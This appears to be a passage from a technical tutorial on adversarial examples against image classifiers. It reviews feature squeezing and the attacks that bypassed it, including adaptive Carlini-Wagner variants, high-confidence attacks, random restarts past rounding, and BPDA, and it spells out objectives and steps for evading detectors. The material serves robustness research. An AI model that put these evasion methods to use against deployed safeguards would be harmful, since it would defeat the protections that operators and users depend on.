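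He, Wei and colleagues explain in *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) that reducing the bit depth removes small changes to many pixels, while smoothing removes large changes to a few. Bit-depth reduction should therefore work against the fast gradient sign method, and smoothing against JSMA.

### From squeezing to detection

A defender could classify the squeezed image and ignore the original. Wiyatno and colleagues note that the inventors of feature squeezing did not consider this reliable and concentrated on detection instead. In an example from Xu and colleagues, an attacker who knows about the 1-bit filter submits an image that looks uniformly grey, with every pixel at 0.499 or 0.501, and the filter turns it into whatever black-and-white picture the attacker chose.

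The detector therefore compares the network's answers. It

1. runs the network on the original image and on each squeezed version;
2. adds up the absolute differences between the original probabilities and those for each squeezed version;
3. takes the largest of these sums as the image's score;
4. rejects the image if the score exceeds a threshold, and otherwise returns the answer for the original image.

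With squeezers $s_1, s_2, \dots$ the score is

$$\text{score}(x) = \max_k \sum_i \left|F(x)_i - F(s_k(x))_i\right| .$$

Suppose the network gives an image the probabilities 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02, and gives the smoothed version 0.10, 0.85 and 0.05. The differences are 0.85, 0.82 and 0.03, which add up to a score of 1.70. If the smoothed version had instead received 0.94, 0.04 and 0.02, the score would have been 0.02. Scores range from 0 to 2, and half the score is the share of the probability that moves between classes, which is 85% in the first case.

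The defender sets the threshold so that just under 5% of clean images exceed it, which requires no adversarial examples. The thresholds vary widely between datasets. On MNIST the threshold is 0.0029, so the detector would reject even an image that scored 0.02. The MNIST network is over 99% confident on average, and squeezing a clean digit hardly changes its answer. On CIFAR-10 the threshold is 1.1402, so 57% of the probability has to move between classes before the detector rejects an image.

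Taking the maximum means one effective squeezer is enough to expose an attack. But a clean image's score then also comes from whichever squeezer disturbs it most, so the threshold has to be higher than for a single squeezer.

### The first results

In the first version of the paper, from April 2017, Xu and colleagues tested feature squeezing against the fast gradient sign method and JSMA. On MNIST, the 1-bit filter raised accuracy under the fast gradient sign method at $\epsilon=0.3$ from 10.74% to 94.44%. Smoothing with a 3×3 window raised accuracy under JSMA from 1.40% to 97.60%.

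They also tested detection on MNIST, with thresholds that best separated clean images from adversarial ones. Against the fast gradient sign method, a detector with the 1-bit filter and a threshold of 0.3076 correctly labelled 99.74% of images as clean or adversarial. Another detector used both squeezers, and its score also included the difference between the two squeezed images' probabilities. It correctly labelled 98.73% of a mixture of clean images and examples from the two attacks.

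A month later, Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples*, tested 2×2 median smoothing alone against the three attacks that had broken defensive distillation. For each of the first 1,000 test images in MNIST and CIFAR-10, they made six adversarial examples, using a targeted and an untargeted version of each attack.

Smoothing reduced the share of targeted examples that reached their target class from almost all to fewer than 6%. Some of those that missed their target were still misclassified. Among the targeted L0 examples on MNIST, 5.7% still reached the target and 75.8% returned to the correct class, so the network put the remaining 18.5% in some other wrong class. On CIFAR-10, the network correctly classified between 66% and 71% of the smoothed adversarial images, depending on the attack, which is close to its 73.0% accuracy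 on smoothed clean images.

For detection, Xu and colleagues used equal numbers of clean and adversarial images, and again chose the threshold that separated them best.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial images caught | 99.33% | 95.27% |
| Clean images wrongly rejected | 1.73% | 20.27% |
| Overall detection accuracy | 98.80% | 87.50% |

The CIFAR-10 detector would be hard to use because it rejects one clean image in five. If one input in a hundred were adversarial, it would reject about 21 clean images for every adversarial one it caught. Xu and colleagues attribute the false rejections to the underlying network, which classified only 78.3% of the clean images correctly, so its predictions for many of them were unstable.

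They also suggest that such a simple defence worked against such strong attacks because the attacks keep their changes as small as possible, and a squeezer easily disrupts small changes. An adversarial example further from the original input may survive smoothing better.

### The larger test

For the 2018 version, presented at the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS), Xu and colleagues used more accurate networks, added ImageNet and limited false alarms. The 2017 workshop version of *Feature Squeezing* describes the set-up. The networks' accuracy on clean images was 99.43% for MNIST, 94.84% for CIFAR-10 and 68.36% for ImageNet, for which they used MobileNet, a small network common on phones.

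The feature squeezing experiments used eleven attacks, each on the first 100 images that the network classified correctly. Three were untargeted: the fast gradient sign method, the basic iterative method and DeepFool, which searches for a small L2 change by repeatedly treating the classifier as linear. The other eight came from running JSMA and the three Carlini-Wagner attacks with two choices of target each: the next class in the list and the class to which the network gave the lowest probability. The experiments left out DeepFool on MNIST, where it made the digits unrecognisable, and JSMA on ImageNet, where it ran out of memory.

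The fast gradient sign method could change each pixel value by up to 0.3 on MNIST, but only by about 4/255 on CIFAR-10 and 2/255 on ImageNet. The Carlini-Wagner attacks used $\kappa=5$ so that the networks misclassified the examples with high confidence.

Bit-depth reduction could have caused gradient masking, because rounding has a derivative of zero almost everywhere. Xu and colleagues avoided this by computing gradients on the network without the squeezers, so their attacks use full knowledge of the network (white-box) but do not adapt to the squeezers (static).

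The following figures are the network's accuracy on squeezed images. The figures for adversarial images are averages over all the attacks, and include a few attempts that had failed to fool the network even before squeezing.

| Dataset and squeezer | Adversarial images | Clean images |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, none | 13.00% | 99.43% |
| MNIST, 1 bit | 62.70% | 99.33% |
| MNIST, 3×3 median | 55.30% | 98.95% |
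| CIFAR-10, none | 2.27% | 94.84% |
| CIFAR-10, 4 bits | 44.82% | 93.11% |
| CIFAR-10, 2×2 median | 77.27% | 89.29% |
| CIFAR-10, non-local (11-3-4) | 53.00% | 91.18% |
| ImageNet, none | 2.78% | 69.70% |
| ImageNet, 4 bits | 52.11% | 68.00% |
| ImageNet, 2×2 median | 68.11% | 65.40% |
| ImageNet, non-local (11-3-4) | 57.11% | 65.40% |

On ImageNet, the network classified smoothed adversarial images more accurately than smoothed clean ones. This is because the adversarial images were made only from images it had originally classified correctly, while the clean set also included images it had misclassified.

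These averages combine very different results for different attacks. On MNIST, the 1-bit filter restored the correct class for every example from the Carlini-Wagner L-infinity attack, but for none from the L0 attack. The L0 attack changes a few pixels by almost the full range from black to white, and rounding preserves such changes. Xu and colleagues argue that squeezing works by shrinking the space an attacker can search, but the L0 result shows that even the much smaller space of black-and-white digits contains adversarial examples.

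### How many adversarial examples the detector caught

For each dataset, Xu and colleagues tried several combinations of squeezers and reported the one that caught the most. They set the thresholds on half of the images and measured detection on the other half. The NDSS version gives these results for adversarial examples that had fooled the network:

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
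| Squeezers | 1 bit, 2×2 median | 5 bits, 2×2 median, non-local (13-3-2) | 5 bits, 2×2 median, non-local (11-3-4) |
| Adversarial examples caught | 98.15% | 84.53% | 85.94% |
| Clean images rejected | 3.98% | 4.93% | 8.33% |

The paper describes all three false-positive rates as near 5%, although the ImageNet rate is two-thirds above that target. The workshop version used a slightly higher threshold for ImageNet, which lowered the rate to 4.70%, and the detector still caught 85.24% of the adversarial examples.

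Detecting an adversarial example is easier than restoring its correct class, because detection only requires the probabilities to change. In the workshop version, the 1-bit filter on MNIST restored the correct class for 66% of the Carlini-Wagner L2 examples aimed at the least likely class, but detected 99% of them. It restored the correct class for none of the L0 examples, but detected more than half. The workshop version also lists the combined detectors' results by attack. Where there are two figures, the first is for attacks targeting the next class and the second for attacks targeting the least likely class.

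| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | 100% | 27% | 44% |
| Basic iterative method | 99% | 52% | 52% |
| DeepFool | not tested | 80% | 80% |
| Carlini-Wagner L-infinity | 100%, 100% | 97%, 100% | 97%, 100% |
| Carlini-Wagner L2 | 100%, 100% | 99%, 100% | 90%, 100% |
| Carlini-Wagner L0 | 93%, 92% | 98%, 100% | 98%, 100% |
| JSMA | 100%, 100% | 81%, 86% | not tested |

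On MNIST, the squeezers complemented each other. The 1-bit filter alone caught 54% and 57% of two sets of L0 examples, and 2×2 smoothing alone caught 26% of the examples from the basic iterative method. Together they caught at least 92% of the examples from each attack.

On colour images, the detector did worst against the two simplest attacks. The fast gradient sign method fooled the CIFAR-10 network on 85 of 100 images, and the detector caught only 23 of those, although the attacker had taken a single step with no knowledge of the detector. On ImageNet, the basic iterative method fooled the network on all 100 images, and the detector missed 48. The NDSS version found the same weakness. Its best single squeezer against the fast gradient sign method caught only 18.75% of the examples on CIFAR-10 and 35.85% on ImageNet. These percentages are imprecise because each is based on about 50 images,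 but they differ too much from the results for the Carlini-Wagner attacks for the gap to be chance.

The overall detection rate of about 85% is a poor guide to security. Six of the eleven attacks on CIFAR-10 are Carlini-Wagner attacks, which the detector catches almost every time, but an attacker can choose the attack that works best.

Xu and colleagues were surprised by the weak results and suspect that the two simple attacks make larger changes, which squeezers are less suited to removing. This could explain the results for the fast gradient sign method, but it is inconsistent with their measurements for the basic iterative method. On CIFAR-10, that method's changes averaged 0.37 in L2 and 0.008 in L-infinity. The Carlini-Wagner L-infinity attack made larger changes, averaging at least 0.45 in L2 and 0.012 in L-infinity, yet the detector caught nearly all of its examples.

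A better explanation may be how far the examples lie beyond the class boundary. A Carlini-Wagner attack stops increasing the wrong class's lead once it reaches a set margin, while the basic iterative method keeps increasing the loss until it runs out of steps. Squeezing may not be enough to bring its more extreme examples back across the boundary, though the paper does not test this explanation.

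The detection rates also depend on how many false alarms the defender accepts. At matching false-positive rates, Xu and colleagues compared their detector with MagNet, a defence that needs an extra network trained to reconstruct clean images. On MNIST, with 0.40% of clean images rejected, feature squeezing caught 78.75% of successful adversarial examples, down from 98.15% when more false alarms were allowed, while MagNet caught 95.61%. On CIFAR-10, with 1.28% of clean images rejected, feature squeezing caught 61.88% and MagNet 50.46%.

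### The case for feature squeezing

*Feature Squeezing: Detecting Adversarial Examples in Deep Neural Networks* mainly argues that the method takes little work and computation. The defender needs no adversarial examples for training and does not have to retrain the network. The squeezers take only a few lines of code, though the detector must run the network once more for each one. The published toolkit, EvadeML-Zoo, contains the paper's models, attacks and detector so that others can repeat the tests.

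Detecting failed attacks can be useful because an online service could then block the attacker before one succeeds. In the NDSS experiments, the detectors flagged between 20% and 25% of the adversarial images that had not fooled the network, several times the rate for clean images.

Squeezing changes only the input, so a defender can combine it with defences that change the network. Xu and colleagues trained an MNIST network on examples from the fast gradient sign method at $\epsilon=0.3$, and it scored 92.05% when they attacked it with the same method at the same strength. An ordinary network with the 1-bit filter scored 94.44%, and the adversarially trained network with the filter scored 96.37%. In a 2018 poster about *Feature Squeezing*, they report that the combination was also often the most accurate when they trained with projected gradient descent.

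The comparison favours the filter because the attack was not designed to counter it, whereas adversarial training adds no separate component for an attacker to overlook. The experiment was also limited to MNIST, where most pixels are so close to black or white that a 1-bit filter removes most changes of 0.3. On CIFAR-10, the same filter would have severely reduced the network's accuracy on clean images.

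Xu and colleagues expect that removing detail the classifier doesn't need will also work beyond images. For example, lowering the sampling rate of a recording can disrupt hidden voice commands, and correcting the spelling of a comment can stop people from evading a filter for abusive language.

Xu and colleagues acknowledge the main limit of their results, which is that nearly all of them concern static attackers. To evade a detector, an adaptive attacker has to find an image that the network misclassifies and whose score stays below the detector's threshold. In the May 2017 note, they wrote that this "appears to be non-trivial", but by June He and colleagues had built an attack that did it.

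## How was feature squeezing bypassed?

In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He and colleagues adapted the Carlini-Wagner L2 attack to the detector and evaded it on every image they tried. Xu and colleagues replied that this attack succeeds only by changing the images too much. In *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, Sharma and Chen (2018) evaded a later version of the detector with attacks that took no account of the squeezers.

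### What the attacker has to achieve

To evade the detector, an attacker needs an image that the network misclassifies, and the network's output probabilities must hardly change when the image is squeezed. In practice, the network must misclassify the squeezed versions in the same way.

Suppose the first of three classes is correct, and the network gives an altered image the probabilities 0.03, 0.95 and 0.02. If the smoothed version gets 0.08, 0.90 and 0.02, the score is 0.10. The detector would accept the image with the threshold of 0.3076 from the first version of feature squeezing, but reject it with the later MNIST threshold of 0.0029. It would probably reject the grey image that turns into a digit when rounded with either threshold, because the network is unlikely to give the same answer for a grey square and a digit.

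A poster by Xu and colleagues describes the attacker's objective as having three terms: misclassification, distance and detection score. In the notation used so far, the attacker solves

$$\text{minimise } \|x'-x\|_2^2 + c \cdot f(x') + d \cdot \text{score}(x') \quad \text{such that } x' \in [0,1]^n .$$

The first term keeps the altered image $x'$ close to the original $x$. The second is the logit gap from the Carlini-Wagner attacks, which falls as a wrong class's logit overtakes the correct class's. The third penalises differences between the predictions for $x'$ and for its squeezed versions. The constants $c$ and $d$ weight the last two terms.

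He and colleagues describe a slightly different procedure. They run two copies of the network, one on $x'$ and one on the median-smoothed image $m(x')$, and give the gradients of both equal weight. This amounts to minimising

$$\|x'-x\|_2^2 + c \cdot \left(f(x') + f(m(x'))\right).$$

The attacker uses the score only to discard images that the detector would catch. The attack's loss doesn't need a separate term for the score, because the score is already low when the model assigns both copies of an image to the same wrong class with high confidence. But an untargeted attack can push the two copies towards different wrong classes, which gives a score close to 2, so the attacker still has to check it.

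### Getting past rounding

Gradients pass through median smoothing. Each smoothed pixel equals one of the pixels in its window, so slightly brightening that pixel brightens the smoothed pixel by the same amount. Rounding is harder to attack because a small change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value unchanged, so the gradient is zero.

He and colleagues dealt with this by leaving rounding out of the gradient and checking its effect separately. The attacker

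1. adds a little random noise to the original image;
2. runs the optimiser on the network without rounding;
3. after every step, rounds a copy of the current image and records the unrounded image if the network misclassifies the copy;
4. restarts several times with different noise and keeps the recorded image closest to the original.

The random restarts send the optimiser along different paths, giving it more chances to pass through an image that is still adversarial after rounding. He et al. admit that the optimiser isn't guaranteed to find such an image, and that they rely on it "stumbling across" one.

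An appendix to the preliminary version of *Adversarial Example Defenses* tests a smooth stand-in for rounding, called Gumbel-Softmax. Instead of adjusting a pixel directly, the attacker adjusts the probability of each value the pixel could have after rounding. With 1-bit rounding, for example, a pixel might start with a 30% chance of being white. The attacker draws an image from these probabilities, computes how the loss responds to it, and raises or lowers the chances accordingly. In the usual form of the technique, the attacker keeps a score $a_k$ for each level $k$, adds random noise $g_k$, and computes

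$$p_k = \frac{e^{(a_k+g_k)/T}}{\sum_l e^{(a_l+g_l)/T}} .$$

At a low temperature $T$, nearly all the weight falls on one level, as in a real random choice, but the expression still has a gradient with respect to the scores.

This attack also succeeded on every image, but with much larger changes. Against 1-bit rounding on MNIST, the average L2 distance was 7.49, compared with 3.86 for random restarts. The paper attributes this partly to the attack always producing rounded values. Rounding the original digits to 1 bit already moves them by 2.57. But rounding cannot be the main reason on MNIST, because at 7 bits it moves the digits by only 0.03, and the attack's distance was still 5.63. The search itself must have been inefficient there. On CIFAR-10 at 3 bits, rounding accounts for almost the whole distance (2.27 of 2.32).

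### Results against each squeezer and the combined detector

Warren He and colleagues drew 100 random test images from each dataset, dropped those the network misclassified, and ran untargeted attacks on the rest. The attacks succeeded on every image except 1% of those in the 2-bit test. The figures below are the average L2 distances between the successful adversarial examples and the original images.

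| Defence | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.38 | 0.214 |
| 1 bit | 3.86 | not tested |
| 2 bits | 1.69 | not tested |
| 3 bits | 1.43 | 0.945 |
| 2×2 median | 1.57 | 0.205 |
| 3×3 median | 1.29 | not tested |
| 5×5 median | 0.612 | not tested |
| Combined detector | 4.76 | 0.601 |

Median smoothing gave almost no protection, and the 5×5 filter made attacks easier, more than halving the distance the attacker needed. The strokes of a digit are only a few pixels wide, so a large window probably erases much of the digit even without an attack. Bit-depth reduction helped more. The attacker needed nearly three times the usual distance with 1 bit on MNIST, and more than four times with 3 bits on CIFAR-10.

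The combined detector used 2×2 smoothing on both datasets, with 1-bit rounding on MNIST and 3-bit rounding on CIFAR-10. The adversarial examples that evaded it had average scores of 0.209 on MNIST and 0.168 on CIFAR-10, below the threshold of 0.3076 above which it flagged an image. The CIFAR-10 examples scored lower on average than the original images, which averaged 0.225.

He and colleagues conclude that the combination is at best marginally stronger than bit-depth reduction alone, since it raised the distance by 23% on MNIST and lowered it on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 result needs some caution, because an image with such a low score must nearly always fool the network after rounding too, so evading the whole detector cannot really be easier than evading one of its parts. The attack on rounding alone must have missed closer examples, perhaps because it had no smoothed copy to guide it towards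 changes that survive squeezing. The distances in the table are therefore upper bounds and only roughly measure each squeezer's contribution.

The paper calls all these changes small. On CIFAR-10, a distance of 0.601 spread evenly over the image changes each colour value by less than 3 of the 255 brightness steps. But on MNIST, a distance of 4.76 is the same as turning about 23 black pixels white, compared with 2 for an undefended network, so a viewer could well notice it.

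### Two other combinations of weak defences

*Adversarial Example Defenses* examines more generally whether combining several weak defences produces a strong one. Feature squeezing was one of its three test cases. The second was an ensemble of specialists, proposed by Mahdieh Abbasi and Christian Gagné, which combines a general classifier with classifiers trained on only some of the classes.

For each of the ten MNIST classes, the defender finds the classes it is most often mistaken for under attack by the fast gradient sign method. One specialist learns to distinguish those classes and another learns to distinguish the rest, which makes 20 specialists. If the general classifier and every specialist that knows a class agree on it, the system averages their probabilities. Otherwise it averages the probabilities of all 21 classifiers. This usually lowers the confidence, so the defender can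 reject the image. The defence relies on an attacker being unable to fool all the relevant classifiers at once.

He and colleagues did so by adding up the classifiers' losses. With a randomly chosen target class $t$, they minimised

$$\|x'-x\|_2^2 + c \sum_{j:\, t \in U_j} f_j(x'),$$

where $U_j$ is the set of classes that classifier $j$ knows and $f_j$ is its logit gap. They counted only examples on which the ensemble was more confident than it was on average for clean images (99.97%). The attack succeeded for every image, with an average L2 distance of 3.87. Fooling a single network with similarly high confidence took 3.65, so 20 extra classifiers increased the necessary change by 6%. The specialists did not even help with the confusions they were designed for. When the target was a class that the fast gradient sign method often produces, the average distance was only 3.06.

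The third case combined three independently developed detectors. Gong and colleagues train a second network to tell clean images from adversarial ones. Metzen and colleagues do the same, but their detector reads the classifier's internal layers instead of the image. Feinman and colleagues estimate how typical an image's values are in the last hidden layer. The combined system rejects an image if any detector does.

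To attack it on CIFAR-10, He and colleagues treated rejection as an extra class. Each detector $j$ outputs a number $D_j(x)$, which is positive if it rejects the image. With $D(x)$ as the largest of the three, they defined the logits of a new classifier with $N+1$ classes:

$$G(x)_i = \begin{cases} Z(x)_i & \text{for } i \le N, \\ (D(x)+1)\cdot \max_j Z(x)_j & \text{for } i = N+1. \end{cases}$$

When a detector rejects the image, $D(x)+1$ is greater than 1, so the extra class gets the highest logit, as long as the largest ordinary logit is positive. An ordinary attack on $G$ therefore evades all three detectors if it aims for any wrong class except the extra one. The average L2 distance rose by about 60%, from 0.11 without detectors to 0.18 with them, but He and colleagues still describe the changes to the images as imperceptible.

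They suspected that the detectors shared weaknesses, and tested this by attacking each one separately and submitting the results to the other two.

| Examples made to evade | Also evade Gong | Also evade Metzen | Also evade Feinman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gong | 100% | 43% | 96% |
| Metzen | 51% | 100% | 92% |
| Feinman | 21% | 18% | 100% |

Nearly every adversarial example that evaded Gong's or Metzen's detector also evaded Feinman's, so adding Feinman's to either one contributes little. Gong's and Metzen's detectors work better together, since about half the examples that evaded one failed against the other. But an attack on all the detectors together still found adversarial examples close to the original inputs. An attacker who targets two defences at once can therefore succeed even when the transfer rate between them is low.

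The published version of the paper concludes that combining weak defences "does not automatically improve" robustness, whereas the preliminary version said that combining them does not significantly improve it. The published claim is weaker and fits the evidence better. Three failed combinations don't show that every combination would fail, and all three forced the attacker to make larger changes than a single undefended network did.

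### Why high-confidence examples survive squeezing

Sharma and Chen strengthened existing attacks without adapting them to the squeezers. They did this by raising the parameter $\kappa$, which sets how far the wrong class's logit must exceed the others.

Squeezing usually undoes part of the attacker's change, but an example with a larger lead is further beyond the class boundary and so more likely to stay on the wrong side. A larger lead also keeps the score low, because the softmax probabilities barely change while the lead remains large. Suppose there are two classes and squeezing reduces the wrong class's lead by 8. If the lead was 10, the wrong class's probability falls from 0.99995 to 0.88, and the score is about 0.24. If the lead was 30, the probability is practically 1 both before and after squeezing, and the score is less than one billionth.

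By the same calculation, a confidently misclassified MNIST image must keep a lead of about 6.5 after squeezing to stay below the threshold of 0.0029. The CIFAR-10 threshold of 1.1402 is much looser. It allows the wrong class to fall from a probability of 1 to 0.43, so the squeezed image could return to its correct class without the detector rejecting the original.

Sharma and Chen used the networks, squeezers and thresholds of the 2018 detector, with 100 random test images from each dataset. Besides the Carlini-Wagner L2 attack, they used EAD, the elastic-net attack, which adds a penalty on the sum of the absolute changes to all pixels:

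$$\text{minimise } c \cdot f(x') + \beta\,\|x'-x\|_1 + \|x'-x\|_2^2 .$$

This penalty favours changes concentrated in fewer pixels. With $\beta=0$, the objective is the same as in the Carlini-Wagner attack. The following figures are the percentages of attempts that succeeded against the detector.

| | Carlini-Wagner, untargeted | Carlini-Wagner, least likely class | EAD, untargeted | EAD, least likely class |
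|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, $\kappa=10$ | 0 | 0 | 24 | 7 |
| MNIST, $\kappa=20$ | 15 | 24 | 80 | 78 |
| MNIST, $\kappa=30$ | 64 | 91 | 95 | 93 |
| MNIST, $\kappa=40$ | 87 | 100 | 97 | 100 |
| CIFAR-10, $\kappa=10$ | 32 | 0 | 46 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, $\kappa=30$ | 78 | 6 | 78 | 23 |
| CIFAR-10, $\kappa=50$ | 96 | 94 | 94 | 90 |
| CIFAR-10, $\kappa=70$ | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

At $\kappa=10$ on MNIST, the detector stopped every Carlini-Wagner example, much as Xu and colleagues had found. At $\kappa=40$, it stopped few or none. The near-perfect detection rates for these attacks therefore depended on the setting of $\kappa$, which any attacker can change.

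EAD did better than the Carlini-Wagner attack on MNIST and at low confidence, but at $\kappa=50$ on CIFAR-10 the Carlini-Wagner attack succeeded slightly more often. Sharma and Chen overstate the result when they write that EAD did better in all cases.

They also strengthened the basic iterative method by raising the limit on how much it could change each pixel. On CIFAR-10, it evaded the detector on every image with an average L-infinity distance of 0.07, or 18 of the 255 brightness steps. On MNIST, an untargeted attack needed a distance of 0.9 to do the same, and they acknowledge that those digits are clearly distorted.

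Judging from sample images, Sharma and Chen describe the visual distortion from the other attacks as minimal. Untargeted EAD at $\kappa=30$ on MNIST had an average L2 distance of 3.26, the same L2 distance as turning about 11 black pixels white. Its average L-infinity distance was 0.96, so at least one pixel usually changed by almost the full range. Sharma and Chen recommend testing a defence at the greatest attack strength that leaves the images looking like the originals.

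### The inventors' reply

The NDSS version of *Feature Squeezing* appeared before Sharma and Chen's paper and responds only to the attack by He and colleagues, who had shared their code. Xu and colleagues ran that attack against their newer MNIST network and detector, with the detection threshold lowered from 0.3076 to 0.0029. The examples in the original attack had an average score of 0.209, so most would now be detected. The attack took about 20 seconds per image, roughly 60 times as long as the ordinary Carlini-Wagner L2 attack.

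They then capped the change to each pixel at 0.3, the usual limit for MNIST, and in a separate test randomized the detector. The figures below are the percentages of attempts that succeeded.

| | Untargeted | Next class | Least likely class |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit on the change | 68 | 44 | 24 |
| Change per pixel limited to 0.3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Random rounding cutoff, no limit | 17.0 | 16.2 | 7.6 |
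| Random cutoff, attack adapted to it, no limit | 46.5 | 34.5 | 28.5 |

The random detector draws its rounding cutoff from a normal distribution with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.0625, instead of always using 0.5. An attacker may know this rule but cannot know the next cutoff, so a pixel the attacker has raised to just above 0.5 may still round to black. Xu and colleagues suggest that a defender could also draw a separate cutoff for each pixel, or smooth randomly chosen regions. They distinguish randomization from hiding the model, which fails against transferred examples. Under Kerckhoffs' principle, the random values are the key and the rest of the defence can be public.

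They also tested an attacker who prepares for the randomness by making examples that work at cutoffs of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. This attack regained much of the success that the randomness had taken away. When the target was the least likely class, it succeeded more often against the random detector than the original attack had against the fixed one. The average L2 distance of the untargeted examples rose from 2.80 to 3.63, and Xu and colleagues describe many of the images as unrecognisable or suspicious.

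A similar approach defeated another random defence. Region classification, proposed by Xiaoyu Cao and Neil Gong, classifies 100 random points around an image and returns the most common answer. *Adaptive and Diverse Techniques for Generating Adversarial Examples* (He, 2018) attacked it by choosing 19 random shifts in advance and searching for an image that the network misclassifies both unshifted and under each shift. On MNIST, region classification correctly classified 95% of ordinary low-confidence Carlini-Wagner examples but only 1% of the new ones. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy fell from 71% to 5%. The new examples changed the original images more, on average by about twice as much on MNIST and 37% more on CIFAR-10. The search used only 20 copies of the network, while the defence had to run it 100 times per image. This suggests that an attacker who prepares for a few random outcomes can often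 handle the rest, though it doesn't measure how well random squeezing works.

Despite these results, Xu and colleagues maintain that feature squeezing "substantially changes the challenge an adversary faces". In the slides for their NDSS talk, they present two strategies: training a perfect vision model, which is not yet feasible, and making adversarial examples harder to find. They label the second an "arms race", something the inventors of defensive distillation had denied starting.

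### Which changes should count?

He et al. and Xu et al. agree on most of the facts. Xu et al. accept that an attacker who knows the detector can evade it, and they reproduced the attack. It succeeded on 68% of images instead of 100%, which a different network and a threshold about 100 times lower can explain. The two groups disagree mainly about the perturbation budget. He et al. minimise the L2 distance and call the resulting perturbations small, while Xu et al. argue that success rates are not a useful measure of robustness unless the perturbation size is limited.

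That is true in principle, but the attack does search for small changes, and a limit of 0.3 per pixel is hard to reconcile with the tests in the same paper. Six of the ten static attacks on MNIST had average L-infinity distances above 0.65, and JSMA changed pixels by the full range. Xu and colleagues counted those examples when calculating the detector's success. The untargeted adaptive examples had an L2 distance of 2.80 from the originals, smaller than the average for any of the static attacks, which ranged from 2.87 to 5.91. Rejecting the adaptive examples as too distorted would therefore also mean rejecting many of the examples behind the 98% detection rate.

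It is still unknown whether the MNIST detector can withstand an attacker who may change each pixel by at most 0.3. There is good reason to think it might, since such a change can alter the rounded digit only at its few grey pixels. But the test with the clipped attack is weak evidence for this, because the attack minimises L2 distance, which favours large changes to some pixels, and clipping those changes removes much of their effect. An attacker with a limit of 0.3 would use a search designed for that limit, which neither paper tried.

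The argument about grey pixels does not extend to colour photographs, and Xu and colleagues did not run the adaptive attack on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet because they lacked a suitable implementation of non-local smoothing. Even without an adaptive attack, small changes to colour photographs often escaped detection. In the static tests, the CIFAR-10 detector missed nearly half of the successful examples from the basic iterative method, which changed each value by only about 2 of the 255 brightness steps.

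## What did the two failures have in common, and how should a defence be tested?

The inventors of both defences tested them almost entirely with attacks built for undefended networks. Xu and colleagues added an adaptive attack, designed to beat their specific defence, only after He and colleagues had built one. Testing without adaptive attacks was normal at the time. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues reported in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) that inventors tried adaptive attacks on close to none of the new defences in 2017, one third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020.

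Both defences also hindered the attacker's search more than they removed adversarial examples. On MNIST, distillation made JSMA fail almost every time, but adversarial examples lay only slightly further from the original images than without it. The case against feature squeezing is less clear. He and colleagues needed noticeably larger changes to evade the detector, so squeezing probably did make attacks somewhat harder, especially on MNIST.

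The two defences obstructed attackers in different ways. Distillation inflated the logits until the gradient rounded to zero, so the attacker had to choose another loss to recover the missing information. Feature squeezing left the network's gradients intact but required the squeezed copies of the image to fool the network too. An attacker could add that condition to the loss and optimise it with the rest. Only the rounding squeezer blocked the gradient, and He and colleagues got around it with random restarts, though a more direct method appeared in 2018.

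### Three kinds of obfuscated gradient

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner studied defences whose design inevitably masks the gradient. They call the result an obfuscated gradient, to distinguish it from masking that a network learns during training, and they describe three kinds:

- Shattered gradients do not exist or are wrong. The defence may contain a step that nobody can usefully differentiate, such as rounding, or it may cause numerical errors.
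- Stochastic gradients differ from one run to the next, because the defence randomly alters the image or the network.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients come from very long computations, for instance when a defence runs another network many times to clean up the image. The chain rule multiplies the derivatives of all the steps. A hundred derivatives of 0.5 give a product of about $10^{-30}$, and a hundred derivatives of 2 give about $10^{30}$.

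Distillation does not fit this scheme neatly. Its gradients vanish because of limited numerical precision, not a long computation, so they are more like shattered gradients. The network also learns its large logits during training, so by the strict definition distillation causes ordinary gradient masking.

Each kind has its own remedy. Against a random defence, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws, a method called expectation over transformation. If $t_1, \dots, t_n$ are random versions of the transformation, the attacker follows

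$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \nabla_x\, \text{loss}(t_k(x)),$$

with new draws at every step. One defence in the study randomly switched off neurons, and its inventors had attacked it with a single gradient step. Averaging ten draws per step reduced its accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0% when each pixel value could change by 0.031, or about 8 of the 255 brightness steps.

Drawing new random values at each step can make an attack on a randomized defence much stronger. Another defence randomly resized and padded each image. When its inventors tested it with adversarial examples prepared for a small, fixed set of resizing patterns, accuracy stayed at 32.8%. It fell to zero when the attack used new patterns at each step. Xu and colleagues also used a fixed set of cutoffs to attack their random rounding detector, so their results may understate how often an attacker could beat it.

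When a defence's long computation makes gradients vanish or explode, the attacker can sometimes avoid that computation. Suppose the defence cleans the image with a function $g$. The attacker looks for a function $h$ such that $g(h(z)) = h(z)$ for every $z$, and then searches over $z$. Cleaning leaves every candidate image $h(z)$ unchanged, so the attacker never has to differentiate $g$.

### Getting a gradient through a rounding step

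The remedy for shattered gradients is backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA. Take a network behind the 1-bit filter $s$, which turns every pixel black or white. By the chain rule, the loss responds to pixel $j$ at the rate

$$\frac{\partial\, \text{loss}(s(x))}{\partial x_j} = \frac{\partial\, \text{loss}}{\partial s_j} \cdot \frac{d s_j}{d x_j}.$$

The first factor describes the network and is perfectly usable. The second describes the rounding. It is zero everywhere except at the cutoff of 0.5, where it does not exist, so the product tells the attacker nothing. But a rounded image resembles the original, so rounding behaves roughly like a function that returns its input, and the derivative of that function is 1. The attacker therefore

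1. rounds the current image and runs the network on the result, exactly as the defender would;
2. computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the rounded image;
3. pretends that the second factor is 1, and applies this gradient to the unrounded image;
4. moves the image back within the perturbation budget if necessary, and starts again.

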